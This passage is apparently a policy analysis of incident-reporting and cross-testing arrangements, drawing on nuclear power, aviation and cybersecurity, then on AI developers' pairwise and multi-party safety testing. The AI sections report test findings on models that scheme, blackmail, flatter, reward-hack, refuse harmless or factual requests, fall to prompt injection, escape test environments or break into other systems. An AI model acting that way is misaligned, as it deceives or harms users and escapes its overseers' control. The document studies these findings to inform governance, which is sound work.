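Success rates are a poor guide to whether bilateral or multilateral treaties work better, because governments choose the form to suit the problem. Thompson and Verdier argue that investment treaties are bilateral partly because violations are easy to spot, while human rights treaties are multilateral partly because abuses are hard to monitor and a government can't usefully retaliate by mistreating its own citizens. If countries keep their investment treaties more reliably, the number of signatories may have nothing to do with it.

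Suppose governments solve 80% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, whether they use bilateral or multilateral agreements. If three quarters of bilateral agreements deal with easy problems but only one quarter of multilateral ones do, bilateral agreements will look much better, with a success rate of 67.5% against 42.5%, even though the form of agreement made no difference.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction if governments take uncontroversial matters to a global forum and settle difficult ones privately. Blum noted in 2008 that no systematic data compared the effects of multilateral treaties with those of other forms.

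A better test would follow the same parties as they moved from one form of agreement to the other. Researchers could do this with the tax convention by comparing how quickly countries adopted a rule through it and through ordinary renegotiation. They would still have to account for selection, since governments list the treaties they are willing to change. Studies of AI companies will have the same problem, because companies that sign pairwise testing agreements probably trust each other more than those that don't.

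### When the parties are companies

Companies can make some promises more credibly than states because a court can enforce a contract between companies. They can also move faster: a company's board could approve a reporting agreement in weeks, while the Kyoto Protocol took about seven years to come into force after governments adopted it. And if a developer refuses to take part, its government can require it to, whereas nobody can require India or the United States to join a treaty.

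Punishing outsiders is harder for companies than for states. The nuclear powers could agree to withhold fuel from countries that stayed out of the treaty. If AI developers jointly refused to do business with a rival because it hadn't signed their agreement, they could face an antitrust claim for organising a boycott. Withholding their safety reports from it would probably be easier to defend, but antitrust authorities might still object if the reports gave members a large commercial advantage.

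Companies also change owners more often than countries do. If a competitor bought one of the six developers, the other five would have to work out whether the new owner could read the reports they had shared. If each pair of developers had its own agreement, the answer might depend on five different contracts. A single shared agreement could settle the question once, for example by suspending access until the remaining members approved the new owner.

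Finally, the trade estimates concern much larger groups. The GATT never had fewer than ten members in these data, and in the main analysis its effect didn't disappear until it had about sixty. The estimates therefore provide very little evidence about whether admitting a seventh developer would weaken an agreement among six.

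## Safety reporting in nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity

Companies in several industries already report their failures to a common body so that others can avoid the same ones. American nuclear power has the most demanding of these arrangements.

### Nuclear power: operators who inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In a transcript published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one industry leader recalls that by April and May many of his colleagues saw that they needed a way to help one another with safety. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

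Each nuclear operator had reason to worry about the others' plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote the head of Detroit Edison, who told fellow executives that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee". A government alarmed by one accident can close every nuclear plant, because electricity has other sources. Germany phased out its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

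Operators also share the cost of an accident directly. Each large reactor carries $500 million of liability insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in a common pool must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* puts the total available at about $16.3 billion. The pool probably wasn't the main reason for founding INPO, because in 1979 owners had to contribute at most $5 million per reactor, a much smaller threat than closure.

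This shared exposure gives operators a reason to police one another, but it doesn't make any of them careful. Suppose an accident at one company would cost each of INPO's 22 members $1 billion, and a $50 million precaution would make it one percentage point less likely. The company paying for the precaution would save only $10 million in expected losses, so it does without. The other 21 would save $210 million between them, so they have reason to fund a body that can insist on it.

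INPO is a hub with the same rules for all members. They send it a first record of the most urgent events within six working days and a complete report on ordinary ones within 90 days. INPO screens the reports and sends the lessons to all members as notices at four levels. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two levels, and INPO checks compliance during plant visits, which take place about every two years. A full peer review takes a team of roughly 18 to 25 experts, who also watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies. If every pair of companies had its own agreement instead, each company might have to host inspectors from 21 others.

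Confidentiality protects the companies that report. Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and INPO keeps the details of each plant's evaluation private. One exception is the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which receives the evaluations. The results affect what members pay for insurance, so a poor evaluation can cost a member money even if nothing has gone wrong.

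If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive contacts the member's chief executive, then its board, and INPO can eventually suspend its membership. These steps probably work because the NRC can take harsher action. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's top executives left only after the shutdown and a complaint from INPO to the board.

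INPO also makes an exception to its confidentiality when it finds a breach of federal rules. It tells the company to report the breach to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a legal duty to report would make AI developers less candid with one another. Nuclear operators have kept sharing information under such a duty for more than four decades, although AI companies may have more to hide.

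INPO costs about $110 million a year, or about $5 million per member, and is funded mostly by dues. Members also lend it staff, including an estimated 650 people for short assignments in 2025. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that figure, INPO would pay for itself by preventing eleven such shutdowns a year. A safety test that delays an AI model's release has no such immediate financial return.

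### How much of the improvement is INPO's doing?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO also describes fewer unplanned shutdowns and more reliable safety systems in the chapter it wrote about itself in the NRC report.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every US operator belongs to it and researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and the industry went from 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 to 71 in 1988. About half of the country's reactors later passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) finds that safety improved after these sales. INPO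 covered sold and unsold reactors throughout, so it can't explain the difference between them.

The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. The United States has had roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years for today's fleet, the country would still have had a 5% chance of none. It also came close to another meltdown. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. INPO's inspections hadn't prevented this, and in 2003 INPO began special reviews of such leaks at other plants.

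INPO is also having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. One of the others said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. These companies benefit from the industry's good record whether they join or not, although an accident at one of them could hurt all the others. Insurers may eventually push them to join. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend plans for fewer inspections, so a voluntary body can end up weakening the regulator it depends on.

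### From one country to the world, and from reactors to oil rigs

Operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. INPO represents all US utilities in WANO and runs its Atlanta centre, one of four regional centres. American plants send event reports to WANO through INPO and receive foreign reports the same way. The Atlanta centre's members include two Chinese companies. But according to the NRC report, increasingly complex US export controls have reduced what INPO shares internationally. Export controls could also limit what AI developers share with foreign competitors, even if they all wanted to share.

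The oil industry is a less encouraging example. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, *Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, called on the industry to transform its safety culture. The commission wanted the industry to have a self-policing body like INPO. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon* stresses that this body was meant to supplement government regulation. In 2011, the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. INPO avoids lobbying because doing so could make its judgments less credible.

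### Aviation: a recipient with no power to punish

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. Reporting is voluntary, but a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, even if the FAA learns of the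 violation in another way. Pilots who don't report give up this protection, which doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

Individuals file the reports, so an airline can't suppress one by deciding not to send it. Individual reporting would help with hidden omissions in the reporting game, where six companies had to notice about 43% of them. If ten engineers at an AI company know of an incident, and each independently has a 6% chance of reporting it to an outside body, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will.

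The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic. These reports are useful for finding hazards but can't show how common those hazards are. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, that more pilots have heard about the protection for people who report, or that several people have described the same event.

Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then looked through existing records and found more than 15,000 cases since October 2021 in which airplanes and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. To prevent this kind of failure, INPO checks whether plants have followed its recommendations.

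Countries investigate aviation accidents and serious incidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that established ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The country where an accident happens must investigate it, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may take part. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the annex as a precedent for investigating near misses as well as accidents. ICAO has 193 member states, so separate agreements between pairs of countries on who investigates would be impractical. A country can depart from the annex's standards if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

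### Cybersecurity: many readers, few writers

A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries such as banking and energy to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A company that detects an attack can tell its industry's centre, which warns the other members, usually without naming the source. Members typically pay dues. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims over what they share, but this protection lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time.

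Members who only read the warnings generally keep receiving them, so Olson would expect free-riding. Few contribution rates are available for the centres themselves, but there are figures for a related Department of Homeland Security programme that automatically exchanges technical signs of attacks. In mid-2018, about 190 organisations outside the federal government received its data and six sent any, or about 3%.

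That figure probably overstates free-riding, because many of these organisations had little to report or lacked the staff to prepare data for sharing. A centre can also be useful with few contributors, since a single good warning can protect everyone. But a group of six AI developers might not include even a few willing contributors. A rule that only contributors receive reports would, however, be easier to apply among six companies than among hundreds.

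Large companies seem to want to share their most sensitive information with a smaller group. In 2016, eight of the biggest US banks formed their own group for deeper analysis and sharing, while keeping their ties to the financial industry's existing ISAC, which had thousands of members. Distrust may not be the only reason, since the biggest banks also face threats that a small credit union doesn't. The banks' decision is not direct evidence that companies prefer pairwise agreements, because they chose a group of eight. Many ISACs now let a sender mark each warning for named recipients only, for members, or for wider release. This gives a company some of the control of a pairwise agreement without a separate contract for each recipient.

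When a software flaw affects several companies and one repairs its product first, attackers can study the repair and use the flaw against the others. Researchers and companies therefore practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they keep a flaw secret until repairs are ready and then publish together. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can manage this, so a researcher whose discovery affects 50 companies needs only one contact. The coordinator still has to reach all 50, but it may already know whom to call, and it can set one publication date for all of them.

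It is hard to decide whom to tell about a security flaw before it becomes public, because telling more organizations increases the risk of a leak, while those not told stay unprotected for longer. In 2008, software makers released fixes for a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system on the same day, but the details leaked within two weeks, before many networks had installed the fixes. Google's researchers reported the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws to chip makers in 2017, and the companies told few others for months. Intel didn't tell the US government's cyber response team before the news broke, and smaller cloud providers had to rush to catch up.

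### Copying these models for AI

Several 2026 proposals borrow from these industries or from banking. The table compares the conditions in which each approach developed with those of frontier AI.

| | Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Number of companies | Commercial secrets in reports | Regulator in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, through closures and the liability pool | 22 INPO members | Few | The NRC can shut a plant |
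| Aviation | Partly, through lost public trust | Hundreds of airlines, but individuals report | Few | The FAA can ground aircraft and suspend licences |
| Cybersecurity | Partly, since attackers reuse methods | Up to thousands per centre | Some | Strong in banking, weaker elsewhere |
| Banking | Yes, but governments may rescue banks | Thousands, with 29 ranked as systemically important in 2011 | Many | Supervisors can impose capital rules |
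| Frontier AI | Probably, but rivals may also gain customers | About six large developers | Many | Limited powers to compel reports |

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways to improve AI security. Dedicated systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons among AI companies, other industries and government ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The survey shows that the idea has support, but it records opinions and doesn't measure what such a system would cost. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services. They disclose this conflict of interest, which is more serious for recommendations on testing and auditing than for this one.

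ISACs are a better template for reporting attacks on AI developers than for reporting failures of their models. A company that warns its rivals about a hacker is reporting a crime against it, but when its own model breaks out of a test environment, it is reporting its own mistake, and an accurate report might reveal how it trains or supervises the model. INPO does deal with its members' own mistakes. But nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly sold power in separate territories, so they lost no customers by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

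In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from banking instead. Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a working group with a prepared response. Mehta gives the example of a method that bypasses one company's safeguards and also works on its rivals' systems before any of them can react alone. The clearinghouse would be a hub, and other countries could adopt its common reporting format for their own hubs.

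The second part of the plan resembles the rules that make banks with riskier loans hold more capital. A developer would need stronger controls when a model could do more damage, measured as

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the computing power used to train the model, and *A* and *R* are its autonomy and reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with half the maximum autonomy and a tenth of the maximum reach would score 5% of its *C*. Another measure counts hours of adversarial testing, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of testing through an ordinary interface count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to the model count as 300. This would discourage companies from offering outsiders a lot of superficial testing.

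The formula sets the top of the scale for *A* at the most autonomous system in the industry, and *R* works the same way. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the previous leader's *A* falls from 1 to 0.5 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. A fixed scale seems safer for a tool meant to detect a build-up of risk across the industry, though Mehta regards re-anchoring the scale to each new leader as an advantage.

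Taylor and Wolak argue that banks lacked the nuclear operators' incentive to police one another because governments consider finance essential, which limits the backlash against the whole industry. Regulators with extensive powers also failed to stop excessive risk-taking before 2008, and political influence helped keep them lenient toward the mortgage company Fannie Mae. If governments come to see AI as too important to stop, developers will fear one another's accidents less and have less reason to police one another. Even so, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is reportedly modeled on FINRA, the finance industry's self-regulator for brokers.

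Banking rules also have legal force, while Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. Neither of the US agencies he suggests as coordinators, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can require developers to report incidents. The clearinghouse would therefore depend on companies to volunteer their most embarrassing information.

Even if every incident is reported, someone has to decide which ones other countries need to hear about. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria and test them on ten real and adapted incidents. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a developer's loss of control over a model, would trigger an international alarm even if nobody had been harmed. The precedent for this is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report smallpox. Smaller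 incidents with a common cause would be counted together, as they are under the European Union's rules for computer failures at financial companies.

Five of the ten incidents met the criteria for escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. Slow, widespread harm was harder to classify, so Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks that monitor fraud losses and raise the alarm when these exceed a set limit.

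The authors tested their own criteria on incidents they selected, so the test doesn't show how often officials in different countries would agree or how many false alarms they would have to handle. Applying the criteria also requires information that may exist only inside the company.

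## Pairwise testing and access agreements in AI

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies published detailed findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) reported on Anthropic's models, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported on OpenAI's.

### What the two companies tested

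| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, attempts to get around safeguards, invented facts, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage |
| Access | Public API, some external filters relaxed | Public API, some external filters relaxed |

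An API is the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a model. The filters are separate safety systems around the model. Each company relaxed some of them so the other could see how the model itself behaved. All the models were already on sale.

OpenAI's scheming tests put a model in 13 simulated situations where it could gain by lying or breaking a promise, and ran each one 100 times. The two companies' models performed almost the same. The Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. On factual questions without web search, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more mistakes.

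Anthropic had an AI agent hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best public models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. In a scenario that tempted models to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had modified the scenario for these two models, so it warned against comparing the figures with those for other models.

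Most of the other figures are hard to compare too. Anthropic had built its testing tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused them in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic left out o3-pro, a flagship OpenAI model, because the tools didn't work with it. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, which could make the scenarios harder for OpenAI's models than for Claude. In a test of resistance to forbidden requests, the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automated grader.

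The two reports measured different kinds of refusal. OpenAI counted refusals to answer factual questions, and Claude refused much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests in high-stakes scenarios, and o3 had the highest rate, about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both results can be true, but they don't show which company's models are too cautious.

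Neither company was trying to make exact comparisons. Two companies that wanted to could agree on a protocol beforehand, but if every pair wrote its own, one pair's results still wouldn't be comparable with another's.

The access wasn't quite equal either. OpenAI could read some of the reasoning Claude wrote before answering, and quoted it in its report, but Anthropic couldn't run tests that relied on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Two developers could deal with this in a pairwise agreement by trading one kind of access for another. That would be harder to arrange in a shared agreement that gives every member the same rights.

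### What the exercise cost and changed

OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run", though it thought standardised tools would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues wrote that such coordination "demands substantial logistical investment" and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. Neither report gives staff hours or spending, so the evidence on cost consists of these two differing impressions.

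Running the tests may have taken less effort than preparing them and checking the results. In one fully automated test, an AI investigator examined each of six models 50 times for about half an hour each time, or about 150 hours in total. The elapsed time would be shorter if several runs happened at once. People still had to adapt the tools and read transcripts, and the two companies exchanged results before publication to check that each had used the other's models properly.

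The arrangement started quickly. The companies agreed to it in early summer and finished testing by early July. They published the results about seven weeks later, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5. In this exercise, therefore, neither company tested the other's new models before release.

It is also unclear how much the results changed at either company. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had been developing anyway. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models and improved its tests. The improvement in testing may last longer, because an outside team will try scenarios that the developer hasn't thought of. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's more unusual scenarios as valuable.

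Rivals might also be tempted to make each other look bad. There is little sign of that here, since Anthropic rated o3 at least as highly as its own models and OpenAI corrected a grading error that had made Claude look worse. But the temptation may be stronger in other cases, because here both companies had agreed to publish, both wanted the exercise to go well, and neither had a product launch that depended on the results.

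### A dispute between testing and publication

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the reports, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic did so after discovering that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5. Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers from reverse-engineering its models or using them to build competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard".

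Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and both companies published their findings as planned. But the dispute shows that a company testing a rival's model may depend on a service the rival can withdraw over an unrelated disagreement.

Safety testing can also be hard to distinguish from competitive research. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. The same comparison might help OpenAI find a dangerous behaviour or improve a product. An agreement can list permitted purposes, but the company providing access sees only the requests and has to guess their purpose.

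Testing between only two companies is especially fragile because one dispute can end all of it. If six companies all tested each other's models and two of them had a dispute, each of their models would still have four other testers. An outside evaluator with its own contracts wouldn't be affected by that dispute, although it could have its own dispute with a developer.

### The contract the two companies discussed in 2026

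In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding version of the arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on 21 September. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that the main proposed terms would give each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and that neither would retain the other's data.

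Accounts of what happened next differ. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint describe the talks as still under way in late September. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean news report, places them earlier in the year and says it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a claim that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This third-hand claim, from a column for investors, is weak evidence that the deal is off, but none of these accounts shows that the companies signed anything.

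The proposed terms would have given the companies little more access than they had in 2025, and would have left out the kind of model involved in the July incident. A company might have good commercial reasons for refusing to show a rival its unreleased models, but a warning would be most useful for those models.

The ban on retaining data is probably meant to prevent distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Ehsan points out that anyone who can send questions to a model can collect answers for this purpose. But a tester that has to delete the answers may struggle to prove what it found or to check whether a later version behaves differently. The contract could let testers keep their questions and scores, or have a neutral third party store the answers. An evaluator that doesn't build models has less use for the answers, so a developer could more safely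 let it keep them.

Liability is another obstacle. Elon Musk proposed in September that rival laboratories review one another's models before release. Ehsan quotes him as saying that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a competitor had raised the alarm. Ehsan argues that by agreeing to cross-testing, a company creates a written record of the risks it knew about, which it could avoid by staying out. If so, voluntary cross-testing would be unstable, and only a rule that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of taking part.

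The argument is plausible, but it applies to any credible tester, since a warning from a government institute would also leave a record. Unlike a government institute, a rival may profit if its warning delays a launch. A developer could therefore dismiss a genuine warning as a commercial tactic, or have to spend weeks answering a weak one. The contract would need a way to settle such disagreements, perhaps by having an outside expert repeat the test.

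### Governments as testers

Developers also sign testing agreements with governments. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under each agreement, the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after release. The announcement described the two agreements in the same words, so it does not show whether their detailed terms differed.

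The testing of OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, is one example. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, the institute and its British counterpart had a limited period of access before release, during which they ran separate but complementary tests. They gave OpenAI their findings before the public could use the model, so OpenAI had a chance to act on them first. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic offered no such chance. But a developer that grants access shortly before a launch leaves the testers little time to find problems and itself little time to fix them.

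In 2025, government testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That year, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, more unusual access, letting it examine versions of OpenAI's models without some of their safeguards and read the reasoning of the system that monitors them. Developers are probably more willing to give such access to a government institute than to a rival, because the institute doesn't sell competing models.

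Each of these agreements has two parties, but several developers can each have one with the same institute. If CAISI and the British institute each signed with the same six developers, there would be twelve agreements, and each developer would deal with two sets of testers unless the institutes divided the work. Joint testing by governments can reduce that duplication.

The hub covers only developers that have agreed to take part, and the institute may not be free to tell one developer what it learned about another. Suppose CAISI finds that an attack works on A's model. It could try the same attack on B's model and warn B if the attack succeeds, without revealing that it first worked on A's. To do this, CAISI needs an agreement with A that lets CAISI reuse its own methods. If A insists on keeping the attack itself confidential, B may remain exposed.

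### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. These evaluators could see unreleased models, internal test results and how staff respond to a problem. A rival with only an API account would miss much of this.

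If one evaluator worked for all six developers, six contracts could achieve much of what fifteen pairwise agreements would. The evaluator would learn each company's systems once, apply the same core test to all of them and recognise when a failure at one company was likely at another. It could also tailor the rest of its work, for instance by spending more time on a company whose agents have more freedom to act.

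Whether this happens depends on what the contracts allow. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes negotiations between the companies and possible evaluators. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors.

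If this restriction applied to whole organisations, six developers would need six evaluators. There would still be six contracts, but no hub, because no evaluator would see more than one company. The evaluators could agree on a common test and warn one another, but they would then face the developers' choice between one shared agreement and up to fifteen pairwise ones. If the restriction applied only to individuals, one organisation could send a separate team to each company and have a central group design the tests. Accounting firms already use separate teams to audit competing companies.

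The other dispute is over publication. Both companies had promised evaluators independence, and Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". According to the Reuters report, people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that by 8 October Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said that it removes confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

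Anthropic tailored its two sets of terms to the evaluators, and it's reasonable to be more careful with an unfamiliar evaluator. But the different terms make the reports harder to compare. If a trusted evaluator reports a serious failure at one company and a new evaluator reports none at another, the second company may be safer, or it may have refused to approve a similar finding for publication. A shared minimum, such as the right to publish every result on the common test, would remove some of that doubt while leaving the rest of each contract open to negotiation.

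Developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic said its first evaluator would be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, but hadn't settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. An evaluator that wants contracts with all six developers has a commercial reason not to become known as the harshest. Developers could reduce this pressure by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators, but that would take an agreement among all of them.

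### From one pair to six developers

The arrangements between rivals are the shallowest, at least on paper.

| Arrangement | Models covered | Access | Who could compare developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Released | API, some filters relaxed | Each company, but only with the other |
| Their proposed 2026 contract | Commercial | API, no retention of data | Each company, but only with the other |
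| Government testing | Released and unreleased | Varies, sometimes for a limited period | The institute, across its partners |
| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | "Employee-like", details not settled | An evaluator allowed to work at several companies |

Zaremba of OpenAI and Carlini of Anthropic said after the 2025 exercise that they wanted to cover more areas and future models, and hoped other laboratories would do something similar, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing*. If six developers all tested one another, each round would take 30 sets of tests, five per company. If each company released four major models a year and all its rivals tested every one, that would take 120 sets of tests a year, compared with 24 if one outside evaluator tested each model once.

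The extra 96 may still be useful. If each of five rivals independently has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 83%. The benefit is smaller if they use similar tests, as they probably would to some extent. It also depends on rivals putting real effort into finding problems in someone else's product, which they may not do four times a year for five companies.

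A single evaluator could get some of the same variety by running every developer's tests itself. Anthropic has released several of its tests for anyone to use. Publishing tests requires no agreement between developers, and Bowman and colleagues consider it more scalable than close coordination. However, a developer can train a model to pass a published test without making the model safer in general, so the evaluator would need to keep some tests secret.

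A common test can reveal problems at developers outside a pairwise agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports reward hacking results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a gap in its scoring system instead of doing the task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lowest at 0.8%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%. An agreement between only OpenAI and Anthropic would have left out the developers that did worst on this test.

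Models rank differently on different hazards. Two Gemini 4 models did best against attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. These attacks succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against those two models, and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's models. But nothing about pairwise agreements makes them likely to form where the danger is greatest. Companies choose partners they trust and can learn from, and a developer with poor results has reasons to avoid being tested.

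Developers outside a pair also have no say in its tests. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has objected that leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could let them set the standards for everyone else, as InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the 2025 exercise gives his complaint some support, because Anthropic's tools caused errors in OpenAI's models even though the two companies were cooperating. If customers or regulators adopted a test that two large developers had designed around their own models, a smaller company could score badly for reasons unrelated to safety.

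## Multi-party agreements among AI developers

If two large developers design a test around their own models, one remedy is to bring more companies into the agreement. Six large developers signed a shared agreement through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in March 2025, but it covers warnings, not tests.

### The Forum's sharing agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Representatives of the member companies sit on its operating board, according to the FMF's *Our mission*, and the FMF doesn't lobby.

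The agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members may send one another. The last column of the table is an inference about what a sender would risk.

| Category | Examples | Likely risk to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards), data poisoning | Some embarrassment, and misuse of the flaw if the warning leaks |
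| Threats | Attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Little, since the sender is the victim |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with biological weapons, hack other systems or act autonomously | Rivals learn how advanced an unreleased model is |

If a model escaped its test environment, that would probably count as evidence of a capability of concern, since the category includes autonomy. Its developer could warn the other five companies under terms they had all accepted, but the agreement would not require it to.

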